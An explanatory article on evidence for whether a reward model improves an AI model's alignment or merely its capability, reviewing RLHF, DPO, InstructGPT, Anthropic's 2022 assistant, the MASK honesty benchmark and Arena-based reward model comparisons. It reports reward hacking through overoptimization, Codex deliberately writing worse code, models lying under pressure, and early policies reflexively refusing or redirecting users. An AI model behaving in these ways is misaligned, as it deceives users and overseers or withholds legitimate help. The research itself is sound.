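# What Evidence Shows That a Reward Model Improved Alignment Rather Than Capability

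## Reward models, and what would count as evidence of better alignment

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because a language model fresh from pretraining has learned to predict the next word of internet text and needs further training to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some reward models learn from human comparisons of answers, while others are language models that apply written criteria.

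Researchers who introduce a new reward model usually justify it by showing that a policy performs better after being trained with it. Better performance may mean that the policy behaves more as people want, that it knows more or can do more, or that it writes in a style that judges like. Only the first counts as better alignment, and many of the usual tests respond to all three.

### From answer pairs to a score

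A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team built the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a number.

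To learn from pairs, the reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

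loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable, and a policy that scores 3.1 on a new reward model is not necessarily better than one that scored 2.4 on an old one. The pairs also don't record why the labeler chose one answer over the other.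 The preferred answer may have been more honest, more competent or more pleasantly written, and the reward model learns whatever mix of these best predicts the choices.

### Three uses of the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. As *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

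Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the quantity it maximises has two parts:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

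The worry about accuracy is well founded. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. As a policy optimised against a proxy moved further from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also consider the amount of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This form closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When data is the limiting factor,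 going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the gain by only about 40%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on answer pairs without a reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised objective above, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

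Solving this for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the starting one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy. In the original recipe, people label the pairs. Developers can instead have a separate reward model choose them, for instance by sampling several answers and taking a high scorer as preferred and a low scorer as rejected. The reward model's mistakes then reach the policy as wrong labels.

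### Capability, alignment and the alignment tax

Capability is the knowledge and skill a model can apply. Alignment is how far its behaviour fits the intentions and values it is meant to serve, given what it can do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, counts a model as "intent misaligned" when it produces one output although the user would prefer another, provided that it was able to produce the preferred output and to identify which one the user wanted. A model that writes bad code because it can't do better is therefore not misaligned in this sense. Codex showed signs of misalignment because it wrote worse code than it was able to write when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and the gap grew with model size.

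Rafailov and colleagues make the same distinction with a different example. A model should be able to recognize a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half its answers on the subject.

A looser but more influential definition comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty here includes giving accurate information, and helpfulness includes doing the task efficiently. Both depend partly on ability, so a model can become more aligned by this definition just by learning more. The definition is reasonable for someone building a product, but it doesn't separate alignment from capability, which someone studying what a reward model changed needs to do.

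Training for alignment can also cost ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the alignment tax as a subtraction:

alignment tax = benchmark score before alignment training − score after

If alignment training lowers a model's benchmark score from 70 to 67, the alignment tax is 3 points. Askell and colleagues used the term in 2021 for the effect of a long instructive prompt, which lowered the scores of small models and left those of large ones about level. The first measurements for RLHF came in 2022, with InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to safety updates that disturb what the model learned earlier, but they list other possible causes, including badly calibrated refusals. A model that refuses to answer a benchmark question loses the point even if it could have answered correctly.

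The subtraction can come out negative, and a negative result is harder to interpret because a score can rise without the model learning anything new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model can reach. The formula behind DPO shows how much the first kind can raise a success rate. In an invented example, the starting model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one, and β is 0.2. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of exp(5), about 148, and the success rate goes from 1% to 60%.

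In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in open models of up to 32 billion parameters that had gone through reinforcement learning with automatic answer checkers. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guessing does not seem to explain this, because when the team read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-mathematics questions it had solved, they found at least one correct line of argument for 24 of them.

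This result applies to particular training recipes and does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to problems the model never solves, which give training nothing to reinforce, and argues that a curriculum can overcome it.

Whether elicited ability counts as alignment depends on the definition. Some of it counts by the Codex paper's standard, because the model could already solve the problem, the user wanted it solved, and the model now solves it. But this is alignment with a request for correct mathematics. It isn't evidence that the policy has become more honest or less willing to help with something harmful, which is what readers usually take "alignment" to mean.

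### How a truthfulness score can rise while honesty falls

An invented example shows how capability can hide a loss of alignment. Suppose that a model answers truthfully only when it knows the answer and also states what it believes. Then

truthful answers = share of questions it knows × share of those it answers as it believes

Policy A knows 60% of the answers and states its belief in 90% of those cases, so its truthfulness score is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Policy B knows 75% and states its belief in 80% of those cases, so its score is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. A paper that reported only this score would show a six-point gain, even though B misreports 20% of the answers it knows, compared with 10% for A. If B had stated its belief as often as A, it would have scored 0.675.

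Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that measuring honesty requires comparing a model's output with its beliefs. They had no way to infer those beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate both factors. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. In a separate prompt, they pressure the model to say something false, for example in a press statement. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so the two factors in the invented example also diverge in real systems. The measure has two weaknesses. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a policy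 could improve its honesty score by dodging questions, and the automated grading agreed with human labels in 86% of the cases checked.

### The comparison a valid test needs

The claim that a reward model improved alignment is about the difference between two training runs. Both start from the same policy and use the same prompts and amount of computation, and only the reward model changes. The researchers then measure alignment and capability separately in both resulting policies. In the invented example, this test would show knowledge scores 15 points higher and honesty scores 10 points lower, which clearly would not count as an improvement in alignment.

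Comparing a policy with an earlier checkpoint of itself gives weaker evidence than comparing it with a control run trained on a different reward. The change since the checkpoint includes every effect of the run, such as practice on the prompts and any ability that training with almost any reward would have brought out. The control run has those effects too, so comparing against it removes them.

Two runs with the same β can still move the policy different distances from the reference model. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so doubling the spread of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β. Because the gold score rises and then falls with distance, one reward model may look better only because its run stopped nearer the peak. Researchers can guard against this by comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model, or by reporting results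 over a range of distances.

Papers also tend to conflate the claim that a reward model judges values better, meaning that its scores track what people care about more closely, with the claim that the policy trained with it behaves better. These claims need separate evidence. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that in practice a reward model "is deemed good when it is good for the downstream task", which means its judgement is inferred from the policy's performance. But neither claim reliably implies the other, because a crude reward model may bring out useful behaviour that was already present in the policy, and an accurate one may still have errors that a policy learns to exploit. Malik and colleagues concluded that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF results but does not guarantee them.

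The usual measure of the reward model itself is preference accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% accuracy in predicting the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data, and 69.6% for other labelers. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which leaves little room for higher accuracy.

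For the policy there are four common measures:

- Capability benchmarks set tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests.
- An LLM-judge win rate is the share of comparisons in which a second language model prefers the policy's answer to a rival's, and style can sway it.
- Human ratings put the same kind of choice to people, or ask them to grade single answers.
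- Propensity measures test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

Propensity measures come closest to measuring alignment, but they are also the least mature. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more capability always helps with a task, whereas a tendency such as risk aversion can be too strong or too weak. They therefore score a model by whether its tendency lies within a suitable band, using deliberately easy questions so that lack of skill does not determine the result. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities, with more than 8,000 questions written by a language model. A second language model, which did not see the band each question was meant to test, identified the band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and to within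 one level at both ends for 83.2%.

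## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, 2022: the first way of proving RLHF worked

Later work on reward models copied the kinds of evidence used in two papers from early 2022. In March, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) presented an assistant from Anthropic. Each team asked people to compare the trained model's answers with those of a less trained model, ran some tests of truthfulness and harm, and checked whether scores on standard language benchmarks had fallen.

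OpenAI's training had three stages. GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers written by labelers (supervised fine-tuning). A reward model then learned from the labelers' rankings of model answers, and finally PPO trained the policy against that reward model. OpenAI trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters this way, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Anthropic did not use written demonstrations. Its seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, started from versions that had learned to answer as though a long instructive prompt preceded every question.

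### The raters and their preferences

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers does not seem to have inflated the results. A second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the training labelers did.

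Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instruction following. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from behaviour GPT-3 could already produce.

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the smaller model was much less capable. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, compared with 78% for GPT-3. Greater capability therefore can't explain the preference. This result is the best evidence in the paper that training changed what the model tended to do, at least in following instructions.

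Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork and selected them for the quality of their writing, without checking whether their judgments matched anyone else's. At the time of selection, about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data. The researchers later compared labels and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

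The crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the versions training started from. They also preferred the final assistant to professional writers in about 57% of comparisons, but Bai and colleagues advise treating this result with caution because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions".

### Truthfulness, invented facts and toxicity

To measure truthfulness, both teams used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI measured the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative, because a model can avoid false answers by replying "I have no comment". The largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, compared with 27% for the supervised model and 69% for InstructGPT.

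This is a large gain, and most of it appeared only with RLHF. Its meaning is less clear, because the score mixes knowledge with caution and tends to rise with general capability. For example, simply telling GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain raised its share of true answers from 28% to 57%, while its share of answers that were both true and informative fell slightly.

Whether InstructGPT improved on invented facts depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also reports results for the supervised model, which had only imitated human demonstrations. Its results table gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for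 InstructGPT and 7.8% for the supervised model. InstructGPT therefore invented facts less than half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the supervised model. The supervised model may have invented fewer facts if its answers were shorter, a possibility Ouyang and colleagues raised to explain its low toxicity.

The toxicity results depended on what the user asked for. When asked to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.196 on toxicity, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3. Without such an instruction, the two models scored about the same (0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3). When asked to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. Better instruction following would produce this pattern, which is little evidence of a general tendency to avoid toxic language. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

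### Helpfulness against harmlessness

OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned somewhat different priorities from the ones the labelers later used to judge the policy. Bai and colleagues studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and collected a separate dataset for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which the team treated as the rejected answer.

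A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned to favour answers that the other dataset's labels rejected. Training on a mixture solved most of the problem, and more easily in large reward models. When the team multiplied the weight of the harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter reward model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

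The conflict also showed up in the policies. Some early ones recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they collected the data. A refusal was enough to earn a good harmlessness score, and because crowdworkers had only picked the worse reply, the reward model had no examples of thoughtful responses to harmful requests to learn from. Crowdworkers rated policies trained for helpfulness alone as more helpful than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but could provoke them into harmful replies far more easily. A win rate on ordinary requests would therefore have favoured the more dangerous policy.

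### What happened to capability

Ouyang and colleagues found that plain RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks. To counter this, they kept training the policy on GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. This added a third term to the quantity that PPO maximises:

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Setting γ to 27.8 worked for all model sizes. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not undo the losses, even with β at one hundred times its default.

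The following scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
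| HellaSwag, sentence completion (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The subtraction introduced earlier gives an alignment tax on SQuAD of about 18 points for plain RLHF and roughly zero with the pretraining mix. On translation, the mix reduced the tax from about 13 points to 3. Results were less favourable without worked examples in the prompt. The DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for the final model, but the supervised model scored only 15.8, so reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause of the decline.

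Bai and colleagues did not mix pretraining data into RLHF, and they found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Models below about 10 billion parameters lost capability. After RLHF, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before on prompts without examples and equally well on prompts with them. The team called this an "alignment bonus". The small models may have been at a disadvantage, since nearly all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

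A gain that disappears once the prompt contains examples looks more like a better grasp of the task than new knowledge. Two results support this reading. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. RLHF also raised the 52-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems, but a good prompt raised the score slightly more without RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

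### What the comparisons could not separate

Neither paper's headline result isolates the reward model's effect. The gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT includes the effects of human demonstrations, the reward model's judgements, training on customers' prompts and continued pretraining. In a narrower comparison, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size in 73.4% of cases. But reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which had gone through the demonstrations twice, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the one in the comparison had gone through them 16 times. OpenAI also reported no run with a different reward, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain another reward would have brought.

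Anthropic came closer when Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, each against a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's comparisons all came from conversations with the starting model, while two thirds of the other's came from conversations with improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and neither the amount of data nor the training settings can explain that preference. The two runs differed slightly in their prompts, which the team drew partly from the same comparisons. The experiment tested only helpfulness and did not measure capability separately, so it shows that better preference data produced a policy people liked more, but not whether that policy was better aligned or just more capable.

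Stable benchmark scores show that the policy kept its abilities, but not whether its values improved, worsened or stayed the same. Human ratings have a different problem. A more competent answer is usually also more helpful and accurate, so labelers who prefer it reward competence, helpfulness and accuracy together. They may also reward only the appearance of competence. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Anthropic's reward model also favoured a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance in each of its three most confident mistakes on a separate set of test comparisons.

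Bai and colleagues did not sharply distinguish alignment from capability, writing that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". But one of their tests came closer to separating the two than any other in either paper. They tested Anthropic's code models before and after RLHF on the kind of buggy prompts that had exposed misalignment in Codex, and found no improvement.

### Measuring the alignment tax in 2026

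Researchers still measure the alignment tax mainly by subtracting benchmark scores, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues took Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, and gave it further safety training with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Its score for resisting harmful requests rose from 56.6 to 99.9. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.1 points, while its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, fell by 24. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 12.4 on IFEval. Following instructions was a large part of what OpenAI meant by alignment in 2022, which means much of this "tax" is a trade of one aligned behaviour for another.

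Other definitions of the tax are narrower or broader. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only the drop in a reasoning model's reasoning score after safety training, and treats a steady or higher score as zero tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complex a method is to implement, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to implement. Its own technique, which inserts synthetic text into the training data, had a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of the tax measure different things and recommends reporting safety, fit with preferences and usefulness together.

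The alignment tax can also include a loss of variety in a model's answers, which an accuracy benchmark would miss. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and counted the questions where all ten said essentially the same thing. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the instruction-tuned one. This matters because a common way to detect uncertainty is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers differ. If they never differ, the method can't distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident mistake. The same effect could distort the results of honesty tests such as MASK, which treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.

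Liu attributes the change to alignment, but comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one again tests the whole training pipeline. The size of the effect also varies widely. The share was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, and it depends on the test for whether two answers are the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some fine-tuned models produce more varied outputs than the human data they should match.

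Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the 7-billion-parameter models of the Olmo 3 family, whose developers published a version from every stage of post-training. Across 15 tasks, the reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety of meaning, and the ordinary assistant kept 34%. Nearly all of the reasoning version's loss came during supervised fine-tuning on text from only two teacher models. The assistant lost a further 23 percentage points during DPO. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. In this family, the loss depended on the training data as well as the method, and reinforcement learning did not necessarily cause it.

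Some of the decline in variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the decline remained, so the correct answers themselves had become more alike. On a set of programming problems, 38% remained. The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in creative writing, which has no correct answers to filter by. An LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

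## Nine reward models compared by public votes: Preference Proxy Evaluations

OpenAI's results for InstructGPT did not show how much of the improvement a different reward model would have brought. Frick, Li and colleagues studied a version of that question in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They trained nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and had members of the public vote on the answers. Doing this for every new reward model would cost too much, so they also looked for cheaper tests that predict the votes and released them as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

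### One starting model and nine sets of answer pairs

Each run began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. That model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, had written 7,000 of the prompts, and the rest came from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

All nine reward models scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. For the rejected answer, the team drew a random rank and used it for every reward model. If the draw was 11, for example, each reward model's eleventh-ranked answer was rejected. The team then used DPO with identical settings to train a separate policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.

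The runs therefore differed only in which answers the reward model had picked. DPO uses only the chosen pairs, so differences in score scale don't matter. The policies could still move different distances from the starting model, and the team did not compare them at equal KL divergence. It also trained only one policy per reward model, so the results don't show how much two runs with the same reward model would differ.

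### The votes and the ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

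The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, using one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. Unlike a simple win rate, this takes into account how strong each model's opponents were. On the site's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

For six days in September 2024, the nine policies and three unaltered Llama models competed only against one another. About 6,100 people cast 12,190 votes, or about 2,030 comparisons per model. The table shows the ratings before and after adjusting for style, and each reward model's preference accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes.

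| Reward model used in training | Rating (95% interval) | Style-adjusted rating | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 1209 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 1203 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 1201 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 1197 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 1185 | 60.6% |
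| None (the starting model) | 1178 (1168–1187) | 1177 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 1171 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 1170 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 1170 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 1170 | 59.3% |

The best policy rated 38 points above the starting model, which means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four policies rated below the starting model, but only by 2 to 6 points, well within the margin of error. Four others had intervals entirely above the starting model's. If all nine policies were equally good, ratings this precise would typically spread over about 15 points by chance. They spread over 44, so the choice of reward model did affect how people voted, though not by much.

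The unaltered 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a rating of 1228, 50 points above the starting model. Training with the best reward model raised the starting model's rating by 38 points. Training on 8,000 pairs of its own answers is unlikely to have given the small model the knowledge of a model almost nine times its size. Most of the gain probably came from making the model more likely to give answers that users like, including some correct answers it could already produce.

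These results apply to DPO on one small model. Because the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, the policy had fewer chances to exploit a reward model's errors than under PPO. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Which tests predicted the votes

PPE tests reward models on two kinds of data. The first is the 16,038 Arena votes, which compare answers from 20 well-known models. The second is 2,555 prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, from five benchmarks whose answers can be checked automatically. For each of these prompts, one model wrote 32 answers, and a good reward model should score the correct answers higher than the incorrect ones.

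Preference accuracy on the Arena votes was the best predictor of the policies' ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its scores on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average score. They say this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

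The team also checked whether each reward model ranked the 20 models in the same order as the voters did. How closely the rankings agreed had almost no relation to the ratings of the trained policies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the voters' order best of the nine, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest preference accuracy, and the policy trained with it was rated slightly below the starting model. Errors on individual answers can cancel out when a reward model ranks models over thousands of comparisons, whereas DPO trains on each choice. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may be suited to choosing a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choosing a judge for comparing models.

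Nine reward models are too few to establish any of these correlations firmly. A standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 with nine data points runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team tried many combinations of metrics and prompt categories. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy and rating is about 0.71 for all nine reward models but 0.28 without those two. Several of the researchers had helped develop the Athene models, though the blind voting protects the ratings from favouritism.

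RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning, did worse, with scores that correlated negatively with the policies' ratings. One possible reason is that the team chose reward models that already scored highly on RewardBench, which left little variation in their scores. RewardBench also gives credit for preferring a refusal when a request is harmful, and Arena voters may not share that preference. A benchmark can therefore measure something relevant to alignment even if it doesn't predict votes.

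### A baseline that prefers the longer answer

PPE includes a baseline that always picks the longer of two answers. It matched 59.8% of the Arena votes, slightly more than the 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. On hard prompts alone, the figures were 59.7% and 59.1%.

The large reward model and the length rule both had an overall accuracy near 60% on Arena votes, but they judged answers very differently. When voters had chosen the shorter answer, the large reward model agreed with them 63% of the time, more than any other reward model or LLM judge in the test, while the length rule agreed 6% of the time. When one answer was correct and the other wrong, the large reward model picked the correct one in 61% of cases and the length rule in 46%, which is worse than guessing.

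Frick and colleagues did not train a control policy with the length rule or with pairs chosen at random. Without either control, we can't tell how much of the best policy's 38-point gain a reward model that didn't measure quality would have produced.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

A partial answer comes from a statistical adjustment that LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced in *Does style matter?* (2024). The method adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

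log-odds that A wins = rating gap + a × difference in length + b × difference in markdown

Markdown means formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The fit estimates the weights a and b together with the ratings. The ratings then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. This adjustment changed the order of models on the public leaderboard. Arena found that length had the largest effect and that markdown had smaller effects.

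Adjusting the nine policies' ratings for length and formatting reduced the best policy's lead over the starting model from 38 points to 32, so they account for only about a sixth of the largest gain. The same four policies stayed below the starting model. Preference accuracy on Arena votes predicted the adjusted ratings slightly less well than the original ones, while the tests of correctness predicted both equally well.

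Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the style adjustment beyond length and markdown to emojis and emotional tone. They warn that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Similarly, a longer answer may contain more useful information, in which case adjusting for length removes some real quality along with the padding.

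### What Arena users vote for

The experiment isolates the reward model's effect on how much Arena users like a policy's answers. The votes don't record why users preferred one answer to another, but later researchers have looked for the reasons in other Arena data.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024, shortly before the PPE vote. They had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then measured how well these marks matched the votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, confident statements 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty −0.05. Voters favoured correct answers, but they also favoured confident ones and slightly disliked admissions of limitations or doubt, which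 an honest model sometimes has to make.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) left out questions with objectively correct answers and held length constant. Markdown formatting raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In the examples the team read, the refusals were often appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 data tended instead to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

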